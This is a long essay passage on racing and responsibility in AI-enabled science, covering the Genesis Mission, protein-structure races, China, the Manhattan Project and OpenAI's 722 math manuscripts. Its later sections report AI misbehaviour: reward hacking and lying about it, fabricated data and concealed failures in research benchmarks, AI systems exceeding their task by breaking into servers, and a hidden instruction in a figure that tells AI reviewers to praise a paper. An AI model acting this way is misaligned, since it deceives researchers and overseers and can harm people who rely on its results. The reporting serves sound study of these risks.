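A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, so this knowledge raises the average risk. When everyone knows all the teams' capabilities, the risk depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up. With *e* at 0.5, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a leader that is 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety. Knowing about rivals is therefore dangerous when they are close, but a team that knows it has a large lead has no reason to reduce safety.

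These percentages rest on several strong assumptions and are not forecasts. The first assumption is that safety work slows a team at a fixed rate. If careful work is no slower, a team gains nothing by cutting it, and a later section looks at how often that is so. The second is that there is a single prize, and the third is that only the winner's mistakes do harm. The fourth is that a disaster harms the team that caused it no more than it harms a bystander. A law that made the careless team pay extra would change this and make cutting safety less attractive. The last assumption is that the teams cannot make agreements or inspect one another.

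Much of AI-enabled science doesn't fit these assumptions. Thousands of teams are looking for different results, and most failures harm nobody outside the laboratory. The model fits better where there is one large prize, as there might be for building the first general-purpose AI scientist. The model supports the second premise of the charge, that a race gives its entrants reason to cut safeguards, but that reason can be strong or absent depending on the model's parameters.

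### Racing to solve protein structures

Researchers can look for the same pressure in thousands of finished races in ordinary science. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In the usual method, a biologist grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the atoms to fit the resulting pattern. Spending longer on the crystals or the fitting can make the structure more accurate, but it also gives another team more time to publish first.

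Biologists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps unusually good records. Hill and Stein used them to measure four things:

- Potential: how often other scientists were likely to cite the work. They predicted this from what a biologist would know beforehand, such as which organism the protein comes from and how many papers already discuss it.
- Competition: whether a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's version became public.
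- Speed: the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. This leaves out the months of growing crystals.
- Quality: an index of three technical scores for how detailed the data are and how well the model fits. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so researchers can't inflate them.

The main comparison covers 16,215 new structures from universities and companies, deposited up to 2018. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race, though the chance was still only about one in ten. Biologists finished their structures roughly two and a half months, or 11%, sooner. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure to about the bottom quarter.

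The difficulty of solving important proteins seems to explain only a small part of the quality gap. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, a good guide to difficulty, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared structures from the same laboratory head and found that the more promising ones were still worse, so it is unlikely that careless scientists were just choosing the glamorous projects.

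Hill and Stein's best check compares ordinary laboratories with publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which have less reason to race. These groups try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and write papers about only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so being scooped does them little harm. They took slightly longer on more promising proteins, while ordinary laboratories worked faster. Both did lower-quality work on more promising proteins, but the decline was steeper in ordinary laboratories. From these differences, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened work on promising proteins by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. On the least promising proteins, where there was little to race for, the two kinds of laboratory did about equally good work.

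The structural-genomics groups were also more than a year faster on average, partly because they rarely stopped to write a paper and tended to choose simpler proteins. Yet the quickest teams did not produce the worst structures. Quality suffered specifically when scientists hurried to beat a rival. A programme could make research much faster without causing this problem if the extra speed came from better tools or less paperwork.

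Hill and Stein then asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and randomly told them either that a rival was almost certainly working on it or that one probably wasn't. Those told of a rival expected to spend 11 months finishing the work, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly less checking, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions, with slightly larger cuts to repeating the main experiment or running extra ones. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers, in fields from ecology to optics, gave broadly similar results. The effect on checking is small, though people may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip checks.

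Drug designers need fairly precise structures, and about 35% of those from ordinary laboratories missed a suggested threshold for detail. Other biologists eventually deposited better versions that recovered most of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is rough, and biologists would probably have redone some of the structures anyway as their instruments improved. Mistakes made in a hurry can also be hard to repair in medicine. During AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, staff accidentally gave some volunteers half doses, probably because of time pressure, and some scientists said the error reduced their confidence in the results.

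Structural biologists once relieved the pressure through a custom in which a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein and others usually let that team finish without competition. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. Hill and Stein don't conclude that science needs less competition, because competition also makes people work hard and disclose results sooner.

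All this evidence concerns human researchers working before AI scientists existed, and the archive data end before AlphaFold 2. AI could increase or reduce the pressure to rush. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists hurry more when a rival is more likely to have started the same project. AI makes projects easier to start, which could make such rivals more likely. But if AI also makes checking quicker, a team loses less of its lead by checking its work. The person who sets an AI scientist's deadline usually has a career to protect, even though the AI does not.

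### The argument from China

Governments reason the same way about whole countries. If the United States slows down to add safeguards and China does not, the argument goes, China takes the lead and gains a lasting advantage, perhaps a weapon or control of an industry. China may use that advantage badly or take less care in gaining it. On this view, American restraint weakens America without making the world safer.

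The Trump administration accepts most of this. The executive order that created Genesis, published in the Federal Register, describes earlier policies as "actions to win that race". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists winning and staying ahead in the AI race among the mission's purposes. In April 2026, Gil also warned about falling behind China.

Free Malaysia Today's *Trump launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to speed AI-driven research* (2025) described the order as part of a "low-regulation strategy" for staying ahead of China, and reported that the White House was seeking legal ways to stop American states from applying their own AI rules. This is some evidence that race thinking affects policy on safeguards, but it doesn't show that anyone has removed a particular check from a Genesis laboratory.

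The administration has been less consistent about money. Scientific American pointed out that the order set no budget for the mission and came while federal agencies were making deep cuts to research grants. A government that believed it was in a close scientific race would presumably protect its own scientists' funding. The administration may see AI as the race and the rest of science as a place to save money, but then competition with China is a much better argument for AI development than for AI-enabled science.

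How much a safeguard endangers the lead depends on how close the contest is. A two-week check won't erase a two-year lead, and skipping it won't help a country that is two years behind. The argument holds only if the rivals are nearly level in the work that the safeguard would slow. There is little public evidence on this. China's "AI Plus" plan shows that it intends to compete, but neither the plan nor a warning from an official seeking a larger budget measures progress. Rankings of general-purpose models are weak evidence of which country is closer to a working fusion plant or a new antibiotic. Useful evidence would compare the two countries field by field and estimate how many months separate them.

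The argument for racing China also depends on the lead lasting, but a rival can start using a published result within days. The argument is much stronger for secret work on weapons or code-breaking. Such work is a small part of a science programme, so officials who apply the argument to the whole programme overstate its urgency.

Officials in Beijing could make the same argument about Washington. If both governments accepted it, both would drop safeguards and neither would gain on the other, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. The argument is a reason not to slow down alone, but it doesn't justify refusing a safeguard that both countries would adopt. A later section covers such agreements.

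#### Whether talk of a race creates one

Critics say that leaders who talk about a race help to start it. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* argues that the perception of an AI arms race is itself likely to speed up risky development. The claim is hard to test on governments, but Hill and Stein's survey is a fair test on scientists. The groups of researchers differed only in what they had read about imaginary rivals, and that was enough to take six months off their plans.

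Talk can also change how much people mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues' model represents as *e*. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50%, even if the technology stays the same. A president who describes a rival's success as a national defeat presumably raises *e*, at least among people who believe him.

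Grace adds that most of the public has little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame or money may care a great deal. In Grace's view, calling their contest a national race makes their interests look like everyone's. The point applies to Genesis, whose corporate partners are also commercial rivals.

This objection has limits. Race talk can make a contest more dangerous than it needs to be, but that doesn't mean the contest is imaginary. A country can exaggerate a real rival, and China would probably not abandon its plans if American officials stopped talking about them.

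#### Races that nobody wins

Grace's other objection is that finishing first may bring no benefit. She compares AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but that Bob may sprint anyway and be less careful about it. If the danger is a very capable AI that pursues its own goals, she argues, the AI may end up in control whoever finishes first, so rushing may be a mistake even for someone who cares only about themselves. In her 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more.

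The conclusion depends on conditions she lists. Going slower has to add a useful amount of safety, and coming second has to be a smaller loss than falling through the ice. It also matters how far one party's caution protects the others, and whether they respond by slowing down or speeding up. If Bob sprints regardless and everyone drowns when he falls, walking slowly gains very little. Someone who thinks China will rush whatever happens can therefore accept the ice analogy and still reject her advice, though they would then have good reason to negotiate with China.

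In most AI-enabled science, one group's haste would not cause a disaster for everyone. A laboratory that rushes the design of a magnet, for example, ends up with a poor magnet. Grace's objection is strong where an accident would cross borders, as an engineered virus might, or where the research makes AI systems themselves more capable. In other fields, everyone may benefit from a race, whoever wins. A cancer drug that chemists discover in Shanghai can treat patients in Chicago, if its owner will sell it there at a price they can afford.

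### After the German bomb

Trump compared Genesis with the Manhattan Project, which is a useful case because historians know how that race ended. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and several of the physicists who urged President Roosevelt to act were refugees from Europe who feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Coming second could have meant losing the war, so as far as anyone in America could tell, it was a race in the strict sense.

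Germany was in fact far behind. Its army had decided in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time for the war. In November 1944 the Allies learned how little the Germans had done, when an intelligence mission captured scientific papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory the next month because the reason for the work was gone. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They tested a bomb on 16 July, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan three weeks later.

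Defenders of the project reasonably reply that the war against Japan was killing people every day and the bomb might end it. That is an argument about the harm of delay, and it should be judged by the lives saved and lost. Nobody in Washington seriously feared a Japanese bomb, so no rival was about to finish first. President Truman also wanted news of the test in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which opened the day after the test. By then the project was serving purposes that few of its scientists had joined to serve. Richard Feynman, who worked on it, later said that he had joined because of the Germans and never reconsidered once they were beaten.

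The bomb also helped to start the next race. In June 1945 a group of project scientists in Chicago warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off a nuclear arms race. Stalin already had a small atomic programme, and within two weeks of Hiroshima he made it an urgent priority. With help from spies, Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in August 1949. The American lead had lasted about four years in what may be the clearest technology race of the century.

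The Manhattan Project shows that people can keep hurrying after their reason for hurrying has disappeared, even when that reason was as definite as the threat of a German bomb. A secret wartime weapons project is a poor guide to how chemists will behave on a nine-month grant, but the rivalry with China is a much less definite reason to hurry, and Genesis has no set end point. An official who drops a safeguard because of China should therefore be able to say what news from China would lead them to restore it.

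## Who is responsible for what an AI system finds or does

An official who has to explain why they dropped a safeguard is answerable for that decision. People also use "responsible" in other senses, and after an accident these can point to different people. Someone may:

- have caused the harm, through an act or omission that helped to bring it about;
- have had a duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent it;
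- be answerable for it, as the official is;
- be blameworthy, because they did wrong without a good excuse;
- be legally liable, so that a court or regulator can punish them or make them pay.

In December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was drawing a chemical that ignites in air into a syringe when the plunger came out. The liquid set her clothes on fire. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

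Sangji's handling of the syringe helped cause the fire, but she was not necessarily to blame, since the university and Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the laboratory, were supposed to train and equip her. The state safety regulator fined the university $31,875 over her training and protective clothing. Prosecutors later charged Harran and the university's governing board under labour law. The board settled in 2012. In 2014 Harran accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory without pleading guilty, and a judge eventually dismissed the charges. The university was therefore liable and Harran was answerable. Sangji's family blamed Harran, the university called her death a tragic accident, and no trial resolved the disagreement.

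Harran could at least have found out what his staff were doing that day. If an AI scientist chose the chemical at three in the morning and a robot spilled it on a technician, the head of the laboratory would still have a duty of care, but might not have known that the experiment was happening.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible in such cases. His argument has three main premises:

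1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person could know what it would do and could control it.
2. Machines that learn can change their own rules as they work, so their makers and operators cannot predict what they will do in a particular case.
3. People will go on using these machines, because giving them up is not realistic.

Matthias concluded that learning machines will do some things for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility.

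The first premise is more convincing about blame than about legal liability. In many countries a company that stores explosives has to pay for the damage they cause even if it took every precaution.

The second premise needs updating. Most language models do not change their internal settings after training, but their makers still can't say in advance what a model will do with an unfamiliar task. How well people can follow a system's choices also depends on its design. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. Adam stored its rival hypotheses as logical statements, gave each a probability, and picked experiments to tell them apart. A biologist could in principle read those statements and see why Adam chose an experiment,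 which is much harder with a large neural network.

People can often predict that errors will happen even when they can't predict which ones. A laboratory head may not know which of 500 robot runs will go wrong but still have good reason to expect that a few will. That knowledge is enough to create a duty to prepare for them, so Matthias's responsibility gap is narrower than it first appears.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain the system's actions to those affected. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body that relied on AI. An active responsibility gap arises earlier, when designers and users don't know their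 duties or have little motivation to carry them out.

Closing one of these gaps may leave the others open. If the technician in the example sued and won, the laboratory might still be unable to explain why the software had chosen that chemical. For a public programme such as Genesis, the active and public gaps probably matter most, because they can exist before anything has gone wrong and officials can address them.

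### The person who chose to use it

The main reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to use the machine. A professor who leaves an agent running overnight knows she can't predict what it will do, and she takes that risk because she wants the results. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens made a version of this argument about robot weapons in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), proposing that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever the robot did, as one of the duties of high rank. The law has long made employers pay for harm their staff do at work, often regardless of whether the employer could have prevented it.

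An agreement like this can make someone answerable or liable, but not guilty. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence has not committed his crime. Whether the professor deserves blame depends on how she decided to use the agent, including whether she tested it, limited the chemicals it could order and paid attention to earlier warnings. If she did all this and a freak accident still happened, perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody is when lightning starts a laboratory fire. Most people could accept that, as long as someone compensates the technician and explains what will change.

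Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations deploy a system together. In a Genesis project, a company may supply the model, a national laboratory may run the computers and robots, a university team may write the instructions, and the Department of Energy sets the timetable. Each helps deploy the system, and each could blame the others after an accident. Before they start, they need to agree on who will be responsible if one happens.

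They might also settle it unfairly. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame in the same way, which protects the technology and its makers.

In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Federal investigators gave her distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. She did have some control, so the blame was not entirely misplaced. But people are bad at the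 tedious job Uber had given her, which was to watch a machine that hardly ever required her to intervene.

A junior researcher who approves 300 robot experiments every evening can fairly be held responsible for them only if she has enough information to spot a bad one, enough time to look, and the authority to stop it. A programme that puts her name on the approvals without giving her these makes her the person to blame without adding any oversight.

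### What scientists owe the rest of us

What counts as reasonable care depends on what a scientist's job is. On a narrow view, scientists have a duty to produce true results and report them honestly, and others should decide what happens next. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman defended something like this view in 1947. He thought that making scientists responsible for every use of their discoveries would be unfair and would hinder the work society wants from them.

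In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists share everyone's general duty not to be reckless or negligent. In her view, they need to consider harms that a reasonable person in their position could foresee, though not every remote possibility. She adds that if scientists won't consider these harms, someone else has to, and an outsider could do so properly only by supervising their work closely. Scientists who want freedom in their research therefore have a reason to accept the duty.

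Douglas also argues that the amount of evidence a scientist needs depends on what would happen if the claim were wrong. Suppose an AI system labels 1,000 compounds as non-toxic, and 20 of the labels are wrong. The errors may do little harm if chemists use the list to choose battery additives that they will handle under a fume hood, but they could injure people if doctors use it to pick first doses for volunteers. A scientist with the narrow duty only has to report the 2% error rate in both cases. On Douglas's view, she should also ask what people will use the list for, and require better evidence before anyone gives the compounds to volunteers.

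Gil has said time is short. With a month left before a deadline, a programme leader who held the narrow view could skip a review of possible misuse but would still have to validate the results. A leader who agreed with Douglas would have to do both, though each could be brief for something like a magnet alloy. Douglas's view can also favour speed, because foreseeable harm includes the harm of delay, so this leader would also have to consider patients waiting for a treatment.

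The narrow view is safe only if somebody else watches for the harms that scientists ignore. A leader can't reasonably leave misuse to the regulators and also campaign to remove the regulations. This seems a good reason to prefer Douglas's view in a programme that is trying to move quickly, at least for research that could injure people.

### Standing behind a claim

An AI system can produce a true result, but it's much less clear that it can take responsibility for one. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath makes this argument in *Genesis Mission: why Trump's plan to put AIs in charge of science could backfire* (The Conversation, 2025). He accepts that AlphaFold was a huge advance but objects to leaving people out of science, arguing that scientists have to persuade one another and stand behind what they claim. Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress* similarly describes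 science as a social activity in which researchers don't just collect facts but create knowledge through skilled practice, debate and shared standards.

A scientist who reports a false result can lose her reputation and her next grant, so readers have some reason to trust her, and they can also question her. An AI system has no career to lose, so a programme that automates every step from hypothesis to paper may leave readers without that reason for trust or a person to question, even if the paper is correct.

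The argument is weakest for claims that readers can check completely. When mathematicians write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, nobody has to take the author's word for the logic. The argument is much stronger for experiments, because readers of a chemistry paper usually have to trust that someone weighed the powder and ran the control.

Journals mostly take Bhardwaj's side. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises publishers, said that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to:

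1. contribute substantially to the research;
2. help to write or revise the paper;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all of it.

An AI scientist might do most of what the first two conditions require, but it can't meet the fourth. Someone who types one prompt and receives a finished paper can promise to be accountable, but may not have contributed enough to be an author. Under a strict reading of the rules, such a paper would have no eligible author.

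Naming a human author gives editors someone to question. Taylor & Francis questioned three editors of one of its education journals after finding invented references in an editorial they had written. Their answers did not resolve the problem, and the publisher retracted the piece, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. But naming human authors has not kept invented references out of the literature. Retraction Watch also reports that an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers found at least one invented reference in about one in 277 papers from early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 from 2023.

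Scientists who are enthusiastic about AI also want to keep responsibility with people. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), some of whom developed an AI research system called Denario, expect such systems to search far more hypotheses than people could. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, they want institutions to treat AI as more than an instrument, but they endorse the rule that AI tools are not answerable for results. They suggest that new credit systems could record what an AI contributed without giving it moral or legal responsibility. King expects machines to automate science itself but says that humans remain superior in moral responsibility, and warns that AI scientists could "automate error".

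Neither paper says much about which human should be responsible. Jimenez and colleagues point out that journals generally have to rely on authors to declare their use of AI, and that nobody can police these declarations. They worry less about malicious users than about researchers "outsourcing judgment without noticing it is being outsourced". A researcher in that position may sincerely agree to be accountable for a paper she doesn't understand.

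### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Its previous batch, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had contained ten results. The new manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes companion arguments or alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* repeats Scientific American's report that nearly all the results came from one AI agent responding to one prompt.

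OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of those without a Lean proof might contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. The company also revised 14 others. It says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

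The model produced the sign error, but nobody needs to blame the model, and there is no responsibility gap. OpenAI could not have predicted that particular mistake, but it did expect mistakes, and it chose when to publish. It has also been answerable in some important ways. A research leader publicly confirmed the withdrawals, the withdrawn manuscripts carry explanations, and the company has promised to keep earlier versions available. By comparison, journals often take years to retract a paper.

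It is less clear whether OpenAI met its duty of care. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It could then have released the rest as someone checked them.

One reasonable argument for publishing everything at once is that other mathematicians can't find errors in work they haven't seen, and they may waste months on problems the model has already solved. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to publish promptly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The group also wanted companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind each result. OpenAI estimated the computing power but didn't name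 the model or publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how much a person contributed, and some mathematicians suspect that the model even chose some of the problems.

The release left much of the checking to mathematicians who had not agreed to do it. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Others were delighted, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He may well be right, but someone still has to check which results those are.

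Commercial rivalry played a part in the work leading up to this. In September, the same model had produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it set the model to work on the prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. More than 8,000 people signed a statement complaining that OpenAI had announced its proof without taking time to write it up properly or cite earlier work. This fits the premise that a race gives people reason to cut corners, though the evidence comes partly from the company itself and partly from its critics.

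### Who gets the credit

Being able to say where an idea came from is part of standing behind a claim. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

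Both statements could be true. Claude may have done useful work on the enzymes, and the Copenhagen group may already have known much of what it found. It would matter whether the group's findings influenced the result, but the two statements don't establish that. Claude's own account would be weak evidence, because a language model can't reliably report where its ideas came from.

In a similar dispute, mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's denial.

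When two laboratories dispute credit for a discovery, a university can ask to see notebooks and emails, but in a dispute with an AI company, much of the evidence may be in records that only the company holds. Credit should not depend on who controls the records. The company is in the best position to trace the origins of a discovery it announces, so it seems fair to expect it to do so before the announcement and to let someone independent check. This takes time, and a company racing to announce before a rival has a reason to skip it.

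### When there is more output than anyone can check

Faster research does not by itself make scientists less able to answer for their results. A scientist with a faster computer can answer for hers as well as before if she can still check them. The problem begins when she keeps signing off on results that arrive faster than she can check them.

Suppose a supervisor has ten hours a week to check results, and each takes two hours to check properly. She can check at most five a week. If an AI scientist produces five, she can answer for all of them. If it produces 50, she can properly check one in ten or spend 12 minutes on each. If she signs results she hasn't properly checked, readers know whom to complain to, but her signature gives them no reason to believe the work.

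The October release shows how much longer it can take to check results than to produce them. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro, and a company can run many copies of a model at once. If a mathematician needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, which is optimistic for difficult research, the whole batch would take about 14,400 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. Even finding the relevant papers is slow, because OpenAI's guide to the abstracts is about 40 pages long. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

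Lean reduces *h* but not to zero. It confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Someone also has to understand the result well enough to use it. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the advisory group described publication as the start of a process in which people will need time to fit the work into existing mathematics.

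Another option is to take responsibility for the batch as a whole rather than for each paper. If experts checked 50 randomly chosen manuscripts and found no serious error, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the batch had one. Up to about 40 of the 722 papers could still have serious errors. Mathematicians might accept this if OpenAI stated the rate clearly, since a wrong proof rarely hurts anyone, but approving drug doses this way would be reckless.

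Reviewers can also appear to keep up by having another AI do the checking. Retraction Watch describes a published biomechanics paper in which someone had hidden an instruction for AI reviewers to give it a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. The trick can work only if a human reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot and trusts its answer. The journal then has a reviewer's name on file, but no person has assessed the work.

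## What can go wrong when AI-enabled research goes unchecked

A paper that nobody has assessed may still be correct, so the harm from unchecked research depends on how often it is wrong and what people or machines do with it before someone notices the error. False results are the most common concern. Critics also worry about laboratory accidents, the misuse of biology, and AI systems that go beyond their assigned task, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's servers. The third premise of the charge depends largely on these harms, because many safeguards matter only if they prevent something serious.

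### False results

Developers train AI agents largely by trial and error. An automated scorer grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly, which engineers call reward hacking, training reinforces that behaviour too. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 model to speed up a program. The model tampered with the software that timed the program. When the testers asked it ten times whether the user had intended this, it said no every time.

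Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that agents doing research will aim for good benchmark scores and citations "rather than understanding". In one of Mo's examples, a biology laboratory asks an AI system for 10,000 variants of a compound, and 1% of the suggestions exploit quirks in the dataset instead of real biology. The laboratory will probably test the highest-scoring variants first, and a quirk that inflates a variant's score moves it up the list. If the chemists have time for 200 tests, they could waste up to half of them on these 100 variants.

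An agent can also get a number right without understanding it. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a test of five agents in one physics simulation, reports that agents reproduced the correct measurement when told what to measure. When they had to choose for themselves, three of the five defended their choice with a physically wrong explanation. The sample is small, but a wrong explanation matters because other scientists use explanations to decide what to try next.

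#### How often agents hide a failure

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one, the data file had column headings but no data. An agent could pass by stopping and explaining the problem. Seven models attempted each task once, and human judges compared the 231 runs with checklists the researchers had written in advance.

The judges found outright misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. Another 43 were otherwise unsound, so 34.2% of runs had one problem or the other. The choice of model makes a large difference: Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed misconduct in one of its 33 runs and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12. In Claude's one case, it was given an empty file of sensor readings but reported 2,400 rows of data, gave vibration and temperature figures, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file. An engineer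 who trusted the schedule might have left a failing pump running.

Yang and colleagues then removed the wording that pressed the agents to finish. Undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models invented data as often as before, but they nearly always disclosed it. This is some of the most direct evidence that hurry can corrupt AI-enabled science, because a researcher racing a rival is more likely to tell an agent that it must finish. It also suggests that removing such wording is an easy way to fix part of the problem.

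These tasks were all designed as traps, so 34.2% is not the error rate of ordinary AI-written research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) used 100 tasks taken from current research, which are closer to ordinary work. It reports concealed negative results in 78.1% of analyses, and shortcuts or circular validation (checking a result against the assumptions that produced it) in 69.0%. The agents had often noticed the fault. One agent identified a broken comparison that one line of code would have fixed, but left it broken and opened its abstract with the claim that depended on that comparison.

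The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. In the three SciIntegrity-Bench tasks that tempted agents to report only their favourable measurements, none of the seven models did so. Part of the difference may be that a long project gives an agent more failures to hide, and the two teams may also have counted different things as concealment. Concealment seems to be common in long autonomous projects, but no particular percentage seems reliable.

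#### Why reading the paper is not enough

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source AI scientist systems and found four kinds of fault: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and picking the best result after seeing them all. Detecting these faults reliably required the code and logs of the whole project. Reviewers usually see only the finished manuscript, where the faults are hardest to find.

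*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar result from a test called ResearchArena. When automated reviewers read only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers looked weaker when reviewers could also inspect the code and data. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes an agent that matched a published number almost exactly but used a different subset of the data, so it hadn't tested the published conclusion.

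AI reviewers don't solve this yet. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), audits found that they give inflated scores to papers written by language models and mark down statements that point out risks. The same survey describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though nobody could verify any of them. A programme that pairs an AI author with an AI reviewer could therefore approve much false work without any person being dishonest.

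#### The case that this worry is overstated

People also publish false results. Mo cites a 2015 project that replicated only 36% of the psychology studies it repeated, and a survey of about 1,500 scientists in which more than 70% had failed to reproduce somebody else's experiment. Yang and colleagues did not test human researchers with the same traps, so their figures can't show that AI agents are less honest than people. But careless people make different mistakes from one another, while thousands of laboratories may use the same AI model. If that model makes the same mistake in many of them, their matching results would look like replication.

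The systems are also improving. *MLReplicate* (2026) reports fabricated or unsupported experiments from all four systems that human reviewers examined, and one paper still had "[Dataset Name]" in place of the dataset's name. But some of those systems ran on models from 2024, and newer ones rarely make such obvious errors.

Experiments will catch many of the remaining errors. If an AI system wrongly predicts that a material is stable, chemists will find out when they try to make it. The Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point as Kratsios, that checking has not become cheaper. In experimental fields, the usual harm from a false result is therefore wasted laboratory time. The harm is greater when people act on a result without testing it, as with the maintenance schedule.

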